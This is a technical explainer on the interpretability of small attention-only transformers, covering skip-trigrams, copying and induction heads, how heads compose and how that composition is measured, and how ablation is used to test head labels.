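The direct path works as a table of bigrams, but it doesn't exactly match the bigram statistics of the training text, because the heads also account for some of them. It often seems to help with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

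Each head's term involves three tokens. The source and destination tokens influence how much attention the source gets, and the source and next token determine the effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram and write it as "source … destination, next token", because any number of tokens can come between the source and the destination. In one of their examples, the source is "Israel", the destination is "K", and the head raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

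We can find skip-trigrams by choosing a source token, then listing the destination tokens with the largest entries for it in the expanded QK matrix and the next tokens with the largest entries for it in the expanded OV matrix. The QK list is harder to interpret because attention scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same destination token, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to compare them between destination tokens.

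### Why most of the heads copy

Most heads in the 2021 one-layer models copied (10 of 12 in the model scored by eigenvalues). The models also tended to have a few mainly positional heads, some of which may also copy. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) mentions that Eldan and Li found something similar in transformers trained on TinyStories, where some heads were positional but most captured semantic information.

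Copying is useful because a word that has already appeared in a text is much more likely to appear again, and the bigram table can't account for this because it is the same for every text. Suppose that "otter" follows "the" once in 10,000 times. If "otter" has already occurred, a head might put half of its attention on that word and have an OV entry of 8 from "otter" to itself. This adds 4 to the logit of "otter" and multiplies its odds by about 55, which raises its probability to about 1 in 180.

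Elhage and colleagues found that the QK circuits of copying heads make them attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next. This helps a head avoid raising the logit of "otter" where it is unlikely, such as after "of" or another "otter". If "lambda" has occurred in a mathematical text and the current token is the backslash that begins a LaTeX command, a copying head attends to "lambda" and raises its logit.

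A one-layer model learns in training which tokens can plausibly follow which others, and it can't update these statistics from the current text. If a story always follows "the" with "old otter", a copying head still can't use that pattern to predict "old" rather than "otter" after "the", because its attention to a source token doesn't depend on the token before that source token.

Words that the tokenizer splits are a partial exception. Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word, so " Ralph" with a space may be a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, there is no space, and the same name becomes "R" followed by "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialize in this situation. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

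The head can do this only for names whose fragments it learned in training, although it looks like an induction head completing a name from earlier in the text. It also isn't copying in the strict sense, because " Ralph" and "alph" are different tokens with separate logits. The eigenvalue score could therefore miss a head that did only this.

### When two phrases share a word

A head stores each skip-trigram in two parts, so its effect has roughly the form

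$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where $a$ is the source, $b$ the destination and $c$ the next token. No part of the head depends on all three tokens at once. Elhage and colleagues show that this leads to systematic errors, which they call bugs.

Suppose that one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Then "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no information about which token is attending, so the head also supports "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". If both destinations give "keep" half of their attention, and its OV entries for "mind" and "bay" are both 4, the effects are as follows:

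| Text so far | Effect we would want | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | mind +2, bay 0 | mind +2, bay +2 |
| keep … at | mind 0, bay +2 | mind +2, bay +2 |

Suppose that without this head, the model gives "mind" a probability of 1% and "bay" 0.1% after "in". The head raises these to 6.9% and 0.69%. "Mind" is still ten times as likely as "bay" because the head adds the same amount to both logits. So the error may do little harm if the bigram table already favours the right word. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors and thought that accepting them probably helped the model overall, but they didn't measure how much harm the errors did.

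A second head solves the problem for these two phrases because each head can handle one, but this no longer works when there are more phrases than heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, describes small one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain conflicting skip-trigrams were unusually common. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, which here means storing more skip-trigrams than there are heads to hold them separately.

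They then studied a simpler model with two heads and found an algorithm that handles a large number of conflicting skip-trigrams without any error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes it in terms of numbered tokens, but it would work in the same way for "keep":

- Head A always attends to the current token. At "in" it adds 2 to the logit of "mind", and at "at" it adds 2 to the logit of "bay".
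- Head B attends to "keep" if it is present and then writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, head B attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of what head A writes.

The token "in" therefore makes only "mind" more likely when "keep" is in the text, and the two heads' effects cancel when it isn't. The heads in the trained models didn't have such separate roles, and each handled some of the skip-trigrams. After finding the algorithm, the researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right description.

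The algorithm is also easy to miss when reading skip-trigrams from the weights. Neither head has an OV entry that links "keep" to "mind" or "bay", so the column for "keep" looks as if the word does nothing. "Keep" affects the output only by drawing head B's attention away from the current token. Because source tokens compete for attention in this way, a one-layer model can do more than apply a fixed list of skip-trigrams.

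Skip-trigrams may not be the natural unit in larger models either. A later update from the Transformer Circuits Thread reports significant evidence of attention superposition in real language models. The researchers looked for a preferred size of OV circuit, such as the single dimension that is enough for one skip-trigram, but found a continuous range.

### A one-layer model trained on a single task

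If we train a model on just one task, we know exactly what its heads have to achieve. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used a simplified version of the task with Mary, John and the ball, in which the model must name the person who receives it. There were two kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
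| START John Mary Mary MID | John |
| START John Mary John MID | Mary |

MID is a special token that marks where the model has to answer. With six possible names, there are 60 different prompts. The models had no MLPs or layer normalization, and their residual stream had eight dimensions.

A model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. This makes sense if the head treats all names alike. If it copies, attending to the third name can only raise the wrong answer's logit, so the best it can do is attend equally to the first two names. If it suppresses the names it attends to, the four names that aren't in the prompt get higher logits than the correct one.

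With two heads and the same total number of head dimensions, the model got every prompt right. A simple way to do this is for one head to attend equally to the first two names and raise both by 2, while the other attends to the third name and lowers it by 2. For "John Mary Mary", this leaves John at 2 and every other name at 0. This solution uses skip-trigrams that depend on position, with a fixed effect for each name in each position. Adhikari's claim that skip-trigrams can't solve the task is true only of those that ignore position.

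The trained model resembles this solution in some ways. One head, which Adhikari calls additive, attends about equally to the first two names. All the eigenvalues of its OV circuit are positive, so its copying score is 1. Its attention pattern stayed nearly the same when Adhikari replaced every name's embedding with the average of all six, which is good evidence that the head attends by position. The other head, which Adhikari calls contrastive, writes a vector that points mostly towards the correct name and away from the incorrect one. Half of its OV eigenvalues are positive and half are complex with negative real parts, giving a copying score of 0.55.

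These scores are fairly weak evidence because each head has only four dimensions, and so at most four nonzero eigenvalues. The QK eigenvalues are even harder to interpret. The same ratio is −0.06 for the additive head and −0.65 for the contrastive one, which Adhikari takes as a sign that the contrastive head suppresses attention. But QK eigenvalues describe how a vector scores against itself, as both destination and source. In this model only MID's attention affects the answer, so whether John would attend to John doesn't matter.

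Adhikari reports that the contrastive head always attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two differs from it, but this can't be true of every prompt. "John Mary Mary" and "John Mary John" begin with the same two names in the same positions, so in a one-layer model, the attention score from MID to each of those names is the same in both prompts. The third name can take attention away from both, but it can't change the ratio between them.

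Averaging may explain the discrepancy. Over all 60 prompts, the head gives about half of its attention to the third name and almost a quarter to each of the others. Suppose the head attends much more to John than to Mary and, when John appears twice, favors the third position. It then attends to the first name in "John Mary Mary" and to the third in "Mary John John". Averaged over these two prompts, its attention is split equally between the third name and the one that differs from it, although it isn't split this way on either prompt. This is only a guess about the trained model, but it would produce the reported averages, and checking individual prompts would settle the question.

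### From six names to ordinary text

Adhikari shows that two heads are enough for this task, although GPT-2 Small uses a much more complicated circuit for the natural-language version. Adhikari reports that Wang and colleagues (2023) found several classes of heads in that circuit, which pass information along in multiple steps. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than necessary because the models have to learn many tasks at once.

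Another possible explanation is that ordinary sentences are harder. In the synthetic task, the names are always in the same three positions, so a positional head can find them without recognizing them as names. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position information, accuracy fell to about 70%. Every training batch also contained all 60 prompts, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model would succeed with a new combination of names. Adhikari acknowledges that the study didn't test longer sequences, additional clauses or more varied syntax, and that we don't know when two heads would stop being enough.

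The synthetic task therefore shows only what a small model is capable of. The 2021 models are better evidence of what training on language would lead it to do, because they learned from ordinary text and nobody chose a task for their heads.

### Are these models fully understood?

Elhage and colleagues say that whether one-layer models are "fully understood" depends on what the phrase means. They compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They think the algorithm is no longer mysterious, but that there is far too much information to keep in one's head. For a model with 12 heads and a vocabulary of 50,000, the expanded QK and OV matrices have about 60 billion entries in total, although the model has only about 80 million weights.

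The comparison to a database seems right, but the claim about the algorithm is probably too strong. When some of the same researchers trained toy models on conflicting skip-trigrams in 2023, they could inspect every weight but didn't understand at first how the models solved the task. They had to work out how the heads' effects combined, including when one head cancels another, and no single matrix entry contains that information.

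## Identifying an induction head and the head it depends on

In a one-layer model, a copying head can raise the logit of "otter" after "the", but it can't attend to "otter" based on whether it followed "the" earlier in the text. An induction head can, because a head in an earlier layer has stored information about the preceding token at each position. The induction head's attention pattern shows where the match was, but not how the earlier head made it possible, so we have to examine both heads and the connection between them to identify the mechanism.

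### How two heads find a match

In the sequence START A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, the model should predict B next. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At B, it attends to A and adds a transformed copy of A to the residual stream. The stream at B then encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. The head writes the same vector at B whether or not A appears again.

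At the second A, the induction head in the second layer computes its query from the current token. Its keys come mainly from the previous-token head's output, so the key at B represents A. The query matches this key, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then reads B's own embedding and raises the logit of B.

The copy of A needs its own directions in the residual stream, because otherwise the induction head couldn't distinguish a position that holds A from one that follows A. In a simplified two-layer model, Bietti and colleagues left the previous-token head's value and output weights at their random initial values, and the model still developed an induction head. With enough dimensions, a random matrix turns an embedding into a vector nearly perpendicular to all the original embeddings, and the later head can learn to read that vector. So a previous-token head doesn't need a copying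 OV circuit.

Suppose that a match adds 5 to the attention score and that everything else scores 0. B then gets $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or 97% of the attention. Real previous-token heads are less precise. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two back. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the earlier head puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token and 0.3 on its own:

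| Token | Token before it | Score, perfect earlier head | Attention | Score, 0.7/0.3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | none | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 2.3% |
| A | START | 0 | 0.7% | 1.5 | 10.2% |
| B | A | 5 | 97.4% | 3.5 | 75.1% |
| C | B | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 2.3% |
| A | C | 0 | 0.7% | 1.5 | 10.2% |

B's share falls to about 75% because its key now contains only 0.7 of A, which lowers its score to 3.5, and because the two positions that hold A have 0.3 of A in their keys, which gives each of them a score of 1.5. The induction head therefore copies some A along with B. A stronger match compensates for most of this. If a full match scored 10 instead of 5, B would get 96%.

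Longer texts also need stronger matches, because attention is divided among more tokens. In a context of 2,048 tokens with a perfect previous-token head, a match that adds 5 to B's attention score would give B only 7% of the attention. It would have to add about 11 to give B 97%.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a standard first layer, an attention score depends only on the destination token, the source token and their positions. The token before the source has no effect on it. Compare these two sequences:

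- START A B D C A
- START D B A C A

An induction head should attend to B in the first sequence and to C in the second. But in a first-layer head, neither B's score nor C's changes between the sequences, because B, C and the final A stay in the same positions. Swapping A and D can change the total attention that B and C receive, but not the ratio between them. A first-layer head that attends more to B than to C in one sequence must therefore do so in the other.

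The argument holds for learned, sinusoidal and rotary position encodings. It would fail if the layer mixed each token's key with its neighbour's, a modification Olsson and colleagues used in one of their training experiments.

This rules out an induction head in a standard first layer, but a one-layer model might still guess the right token in other ways. Several heads could combine their effects, and an earlier example showed that a one-layer model can complete some split names. An experiment by Bietti and colleagues helps show how far such methods go. They trained models on sequences of characters that mostly followed the statistics of Shakespeare's text. In each sequence, a few trigger characters were always followed by particular characters. These pairings changed from one sequence to the next, so the model could learn a pairing only from its first occurrence in the sequence.

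On later occurrences, a two-layer model predicted the right character more than 99% of the time when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% of the time when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. These models had MLPs and only one head per layer, so the result doesn't prove anything about attention-only models with many heads, but it suggests that the limitation is serious in practice.

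### Three ways for heads to combine

When a later head reads what an earlier one has written, Elhage and colleagues call this composition. There are three kinds, depending on which of the later head's inputs uses the information:

- In *K-composition*, the later head's keys use it. This changes which source tokens match a given query.
- In *Q-composition*, the later head's queries use it. This changes what the destination token matches.
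- In *V-composition*, the later head's values use it. This changes what the later head moves, but not where it attends.

We can find K- and Q-composition by expanding the attention score of a second-layer head. In an attention-only model that keeps position out of the residual stream, the stream at position $j$ after the first layer is

$$x_j = W_E t_j + \sum_h \sum_k A^h_{j,k}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_k$$

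where $W_{OV}^h$ stands for $W_O^h W_V^h$. The score $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ therefore has a direct part and a part from each first-layer head on both the query side and the key side. With 12 heads in the first layer, this makes $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms for each second-layer head. One compares the two tokens directly, 12 are K-composition terms, 12 are Q-composition terms, and 144 involve both kinds at once. (The position signal adds further terms to the score.)

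The K-composition term for first-layer head $h$ is

$$\sum_k A^h_{j,k}\; t_i^T G\, t_k \qquad \text{with} \qquad G = W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E$$

If $h$ is a perfect previous-token head, the sum reduces to $t_i^T G\, t_{j-1}$, the entry of $G$ in the row for the current token and the column for the token *before* the source. In the example above, $G$ has 5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. An induction head matches tokens through $G$, which is the same size as the expanded QK matrix of a first-layer head.

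V-composition is different because it combines two movements of information into one. If one head moves information from the previous token and a later head does the same with the result, together they move information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its OV circuit is $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. They often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already supply that information.

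A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 virtual heads, whose combined effect could be significant even if each has little effect. To measure their total contribution, Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns and then ran the model with these patterns fixed. In one run they saved every head's output but added none to the residual stream, so each head read only embeddings. In the next run they added those saved outputs in place of the new ones. This run included the direct path and every head acting alone, but no head's values could contribute another head's output. The difference in loss between this run and the ordinary model is the contribution of V-composition, and it was small. Because the patterns stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't measure Q- or K-composition.

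### Identifying the pair

To identify an induction head and its partner in a small attention-only model, we can check four things:

1. The head has a high prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens, with several block lengths.
2. Its OV circuit copies.
3. It has more K-composition with an earlier previous-token head than we would expect by chance.
4. The matrix $G$ for that pair has mostly positive eigenvalues.

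The prefix-matching score is the natural first test, but it can miss some heads. Bietti and colleagues found that the second-layer head attended by induction only after the trigger characters when these were the same in every sequence, but after any repeated character when the triggers varied. A head that attends by induction only after certain triggers would score low on random tokens, because most of them aren't triggers. To detect it, we would need to build the repeated sequences from tokens it responds to.

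A high score and a copying OV circuit are good evidence that the head behaves like an induction head, but they don't show how it finds the match. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay based on research at Redwood Research, distinguishes two definitions of "induction head". The first is a mechanism made up of two heads in an attention-only model, and the essay calls a head that meets this definition a "mechanistic induction head". The second is a pattern of behavior on repeated random tokens, which more complicated combinations of heads could also produce. K-composition and the eigenvalues of $G$ are evidence that a head meets the first, narrower definition.

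We need the eigenvalues because K-composition is measured with a norm, which has no sign. If we reversed the sign of every entry of $G$, the measured composition would be the same, but the head would avoid tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token. If most of the eigenvalues are positive, tokens match themselves on average. Elhage and colleagues describe $G$ as the QK version of a copying matrix.

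As with copying, it's best to inspect the diagonal of $G$ as well as the eigenvalues, and to compare each diagonal entry with the rest of its row. Each row contains one current token's scores against every possible predecessor, and the softmax weighs these scores against each other.

In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of its OV circuit and its QK term $G$ were. All the induction heads were in the corner where both were strongly positive. Because they had first noticed these heads through their K-composition, they considered whether the result was circular. But a large K-composition norm gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in $G$, and K-composition involves only the QK circuit, so it gives no reason to expect a copying OV circuit either. The result is therefore evidence for the mechanism, at least in this model.

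Gradients are a less reliable way to find the partner. When B's score changes slightly, its attention weight $a$ changes by $a(1-a)$ per unit of score. This is 0.25 when B gets half the attention but only about 0.03 when it gets 97%. A gradient-based method can therefore attribute almost nothing to the token before B when the head attends to B most strongly. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues suggest induction heads as a test case for such methods.

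### Measuring composition from the weights

Elhage and colleagues measure K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. For Q-composition, we replace $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ with its transpose. For V-composition, we replace it with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the earlier head writes only to directions that the later head's keys ignore.

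Even unrelated heads overlap a little in a stream of limited size, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. If we rotate one of the two matrices at random, the squared score averages 1 divided by the width of the stream, which gives a score of about 0.036 for a width of 768. Most pairs of heads in their model scored well below this baseline, which suggests that training had moved heads into separate parts of the stream.

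The original diagram for the two-layer model showed only K-composition, and only with one first-layer head. This turned out to be partly the result of the software error mentioned earlier. Elhage and colleagues meant to calculate the first of these norms but calculated the second, or a similar rearrangement:

$$\lVert W_Q^{h_2 T} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} \rVert \qquad\qquad \lVert W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} W_Q^{h_2 T} \rVert$$

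The second norm is large only if the later head builds its query from the same directions that the earlier head copies into the later head's key. This happens in an induction pair, where the query represents A and the key must too. The faulty measure therefore picked out induction pairs very well, but it filtered out other kinds of composition.

The previous-token head is as important in the corrected diagram as in the original. The corrected diagram also shows more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head mechanism is therefore still a good description of the main connection in this model, but it is incomplete for at least two of the induction heads.

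### Newer measures

The composition score has worked less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

Merullo and colleagues suspected that heads communicate through only a few directions, which the score for the whole matrix obscures. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into its 64 parts, and then calculated the composition score for every part separately. They tested the method on heads that help to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the ball:

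- A *duplicate-token head* attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name has occurred before.
- *Inhibition heads* use this signal in their values (V-composition).
- A *mover head* copies a name to the output. The inhibition heads change its queries so that it attends less to "John" (Q-composition).

For these connections, one or two of the 64 parts stood out. In one inhibition head, a single part scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Removing the best-scoring part from an inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%.

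But the method didn't help with induction. When Merullo and colleagues examined previous-token head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero) and induction head 5.5, no part of the matrix stood out, possibly because much more information has to pass between these heads. Indicating which of two names to avoid takes a single direction, while recording which of 50,000 tokens came before presumably takes many. If so, the connection between an induction head and its previous-token head is probably spread over many parts, and a search for one dominant part will miss it.

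Yamagiwa and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in January 2026, and counted how many directions two heads share, regardless of how strongly each head uses them. For K-composition, they take the space to which the earlier head's output matrix can write and the space from which the later head's key matrix can read. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these spaces, the projection kernel is

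$$\lVert U^T U' \rVert^2$$

For heads with 64 dimensions, this measure ranges from 0, when the spaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they are identical. For random spaces in a 768-dimensional stream, its expected value is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

To see how the two measures differ, suppose the earlier head writes with a strength of 10 in one direction and a strength of 1 in each of 63 others, and the later head's QK circuit reads with the same strengths.

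| What the heads share | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong direction | 0.61 | 1 |
| Only the 63 weak directions | 0.05 | 63 |
| What we would expect by chance | about 0.04 | about 5.3 |

The composition score is barely above chance for heads that share 63 of their 64 directions. If previous-token heads use many directions to pass information to induction heads, the projection kernel should be better than the composition score at finding them.

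The evidence so far supports this. Yamagiwa and colleagues examined the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The kernel was large for the strongest induction head paired with either previous-token head, and small for all other pairs of heads. The composition score was large for only one of these two pairs and fairly high for many others. In GPT-2 Small, the 20 highest kernel values for K-composition include connections from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to induction heads. The composition score also found such connections, but fewer.

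They also ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers of GPT-2 Small, and checked whether the highest-ranking pairs contained heads that researchers had labelled in work on the Mary and John task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the kernel scored 0.451 for K-composition and the composition score 0.352. A quarter of the heads had labels, so a random ranking would get about 0.25. But the kernel's advantage may depend on the model. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a version of the composition score that used only the output and key matrices did slightly better than the kernel, with 0.379 against 0.369.

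A high kernel value also doesn't show that two heads have a special relationship. Head 4.7 in GPT-2 Small had high values with many later heads because it attends mainly to the current token and writes to directions that many heads read. The kernel uses neither the later head's query weights nor the earlier head's value weights, so we still need $G$ to show that the query and key match the same token.

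Rotary encodings complicate this analysis because the rotation depends on position, so a head has no single matrix $W_{QK}$. Merullo and colleagues couldn't calculate Q- and K-composition scores for such models, and suggested using the query and key matrices separately. The projection kernel already uses them separately, but it ignores the rotation.

We can also explain individual attention scores instead of looking for connections that hold for every text. A Transformer Circuits Thread update does this with QK attributions, which split a score into contributions from pairs of interpretable parts, as in the work of Kamath and colleagues. In an attention-only model, we can do something similar with the terms above. We run the model on a repeated random sequence and add up each earlier head's K-composition term at the induction target. If the previous-token head supplies most of the difference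 between the target's score and the other scores in the row, it is the head that the induction head depends on for that input.

### Similar heads and other routes

*Duplicate-token heads* are easy to confuse with induction heads because both respond to repetition. But a duplicate-token head can compare the current token with earlier ones directly, so it needs no composition and can be in the first layer. There, its expanded QK matrix will have large diagonal entries.

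A head that uses only this comparison will also attend to the current token, which always matches itself. If a match adds 5 to the attention score, the final A in START A B C A gives 49.5% of its attention to each A, including itself. A duplicate-token head therefore also needs positional information to avoid attending to the current token.

The output of a duplicate-token head can be quite simple. Merullo and colleagues ran duplicate-token head 3.0 in GPT-2 Small on long random sequences with some repeated tokens. Two of its 64 output directions were enough to separate the repeated tokens from the others fairly well. This would help later heads respond to repetition, but an induction head has to copy a particular token.

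*Heads that match two preceding tokens* are induction heads that match the token before the current one as well as the current token. In the sequence START K R M X R Z K R, the current token, R, has appeared twice before, followed once by M and once by Z. If a match adds 5 to the attention score before softmax, an induction head that matches only R gives M and Z 49% of its attention each. But the current R follows K, as does the R before M. If matching K as well adds 3, M gets 95% and Z gets 5%.

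This second match compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the source. Information about the former comes through Q-composition with a previous-token head, and information about the latter comes through K-composition with a head that attends further back. The match is therefore one of the 144 terms that involve both kinds of composition. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose. The extra connections in their corrected diagram are consistent with this, although the diagram alone doesn't show what the heads match.

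Unlike a single repeated block, sequences like the one above can reveal this difference and other preferences among several possible matches. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B preferred the token after the most recent match, some preferred the token after the earliest one, and some took into account which tokens came before the match.

*Position-shifting heads* have the same attention pattern as ordinary induction heads but use a different mechanism. In START A B C A, a duplicate-token head attends from the second A to the first, at position 1, and copies its position vector. The position-shifting head, in a later layer, shifts this vector by one in its query and so attends to B at position 2. This mechanism uses Q-composition with a duplicate-token head, whereas the standard one uses K-composition with a previous-token head.

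With the two-coordinate position vectors from the earlier example, $p_t = (\cos t, \sin t)$, the later head's $W_{QK}$ has to turn each source's position vector back by one step. The score of position $j$ is then

$$p_1^T W_{QK}\, p_j = \cos(1-(j-1)) = \cos(2-j)$$

which has its maximum at position 2. A previous-token head uses the same rotation in the opposite direction.

Elhage and colleagues note that this route works only if the model puts position vectors in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, because a head's OV circuit has to copy them.

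| Type of head | Where it attends from the second A | Earlier head it reads from | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | The first A | None needed | None needed |
| Standard induction | B | Previous-token head | K |
| Two-token match | B, more strongly if the preceding tokens also match | Heads that attend one and two tokens back | Q and K |
| Position-shifting | B | Duplicate-token head | Q |

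A position-shifting head would get a high prefix-matching score and could have a copying OV circuit, so it would meet the behavioral definition of an induction head. But it wouldn't need a previous-token head, and its $G$ wouldn't need positive eigenvalues, because the duplicate-token head has already matched the tokens. So when a head in GPT-2 has a high prefix-matching score but no clear K-composition with a previous-token head, we should check its Q-composition with duplicate-token heads before concluding that the K-composition measure failed to detect a previous-token head.

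## Testing a label by changing the model

A head can attend to the right tokens and write the right vectors, at least on the inputs we chose, even if the model doesn't need it. We therefore treat a label based on attention scores and weights as a hypothesis, which we can test by changing the head and checking whether the model's predictions change as the label implies.

If a head works as an induction head on ordinary text, removing it should make the model worse, mainly where the text repeats an earlier continuation. Removing other heads from the same layer should do less damage there. If we replace the head's attention pattern with one computed from the induction rule, the model should work almost as well as before. We can still call a head a previous-token head even if removing it makes no difference.

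The simplest interventions test only whether a head matters. The more demanding ones test whether it matters for the reason its label implies.

### Removing a head's output

*Zero ablation* sets the head's output to zero at every position. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over many texts. *Resampling ablation* replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen text.

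Suppose an induction head writes along a single direction. At four out of five positions, it finds no match, attends to the first token and writes a value of 2. At the other positions, it finds a match and writes a value of 7.

| | No match | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Intact head | 2 | 7 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 3 |
| Resampling ablation | Usually 2, sometimes 7 | Usually 2, sometimes 7 |

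All three interventions break the connection between finding a match and writing a 7. Zero ablation also removes the 2 that the head writes when it finds no match. If later layers rely on that constant, the model gets worse even where there is no match, and the head looks more important than it is. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with a constant 3, which the intact head never writes, so later layers receive a value that didn't occur in training. If a 3 happens to correct some unrelated error on the test texts, the head will look harmful.

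Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends resampling. Resampling replaces the head's output with one it produced on another text, so it tests whether the original output carries useful information about this text. But the replacement can support a wrong token, such as a 7 where none belongs, so the loss may rise by more than it would if the head added nothing.

None of these methods works well on a single head if other heads do the same job. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories, mixed with texts that gave a "secret code" and later asked for it. Four heads in the first layer attended from the question back to the code. Zero ablation had these effects on the model's accuracy:

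| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| One of the four | 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% or 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four others in the same layer | 84.7% |
| All 16 in the layer | 12.9% |

The four single-head drops add up to 36.6 percentage points, but removing the whole group causes a drop of 69.2 points. Tested one at a time, three of these heads would look fairly unimportant.

The last two rows are controls. Removing four other heads shows that losing any four would not have done the same damage, and removing the whole layer shows how large the effect could be. The results of such controls aren't always so clear. In the 124-million-parameter model, removing six selected heads reduced accuracy on random sequences from 16.1% to 0.85%, but removing six random heads from the same layers reduced it to 10.6%. About a third of the damage might therefore have come from losing any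 six heads in those layers.

Three of those six were induction heads, and removing any one of them alone lowered performance by 5 to 10 points. The others were previous-token heads, and removing any one of those lowered it by at most 1 point. This small drop doesn't contradict their label, because the model has several previous-token heads and the remaining ones may have compensated.

A successful ablation also doesn't show that we have found all the relevant heads. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model again from a different random start and selected four heads in its last two layers. Removing them reduced accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. But removing four first-layer heads that the method hadn't selected in this model reduced it to 25.1%.

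### Keeping the other attention patterns

Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which can change both where they attend and what they move. A *full ablation* allows both changes. Olsson and colleagues mainly used a *pattern-preserving ablation*, which allows only the change in what later heads move. They recorded the intact model's attention patterns, then set one head's output to zero while keeping the recorded patterns in place. Removing the head could then affect the logits directly or through later heads' values, but not through their queries and keys.

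The two ablations give very different results for a previous-token head that an induction head depends on. After a full ablation, the induction head can no longer find its matches. After a pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head still attends to the right tokens, because its pattern was recorded in a run where the previous-token head was working. Someone who used only the pattern-preserving ablation might conclude that the previous-token head does nothing.

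Comparing a full ablation with a pattern-preserving one shows how much of a head's effect on the loss comes from changing later attention patterns. If the full ablation raises the loss by 0.30 and the pattern-preserving one by 0.02, the other 0.28 comes from those changes. For a head in the last layer, the two results are the same because there are no later heads.

### Where small models get their in-context learning

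Olsson and colleagues ablated single heads more than 50,000 times in small models with up to six layers. They repeated the process throughout training and evaluated each ablation on 10,000 examples. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In the attention-only models, almost all of it appeared to come from induction heads, from the time these heads started to form until the end of training.

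The ablations preserved attention patterns, so when the researchers removed a previous-token head, the induction heads kept the patterns it had made possible. The result therefore doesn't mean that previous-token heads were unnecessary.

Strangely, removing most of the other heads *increased* the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens in two ways, from its general knowledge of language or from earlier text. If removing a head damages the general knowledge, the model can still use earlier text to predict some of the affected tokens. It has more earlier text to use at token 500 than at token 50. Here is an invented example:

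| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.50 | 3.10 | 0.40 |
| Without its induction head | 3.50 | 3.45 | 0.05 |
| Without another head | 3.90 | 3.30 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the score has improved even though the model has become worse at both positions, so it is best to report both losses along with the difference.

The researchers also used a measure that doesn't depend on these two positions. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the short period of training when induction heads form, and compared this with how it changed when they removed a head. Removing an induction head tended to reverse the changes from that period, so tokens that had become easier to predict became harder again.

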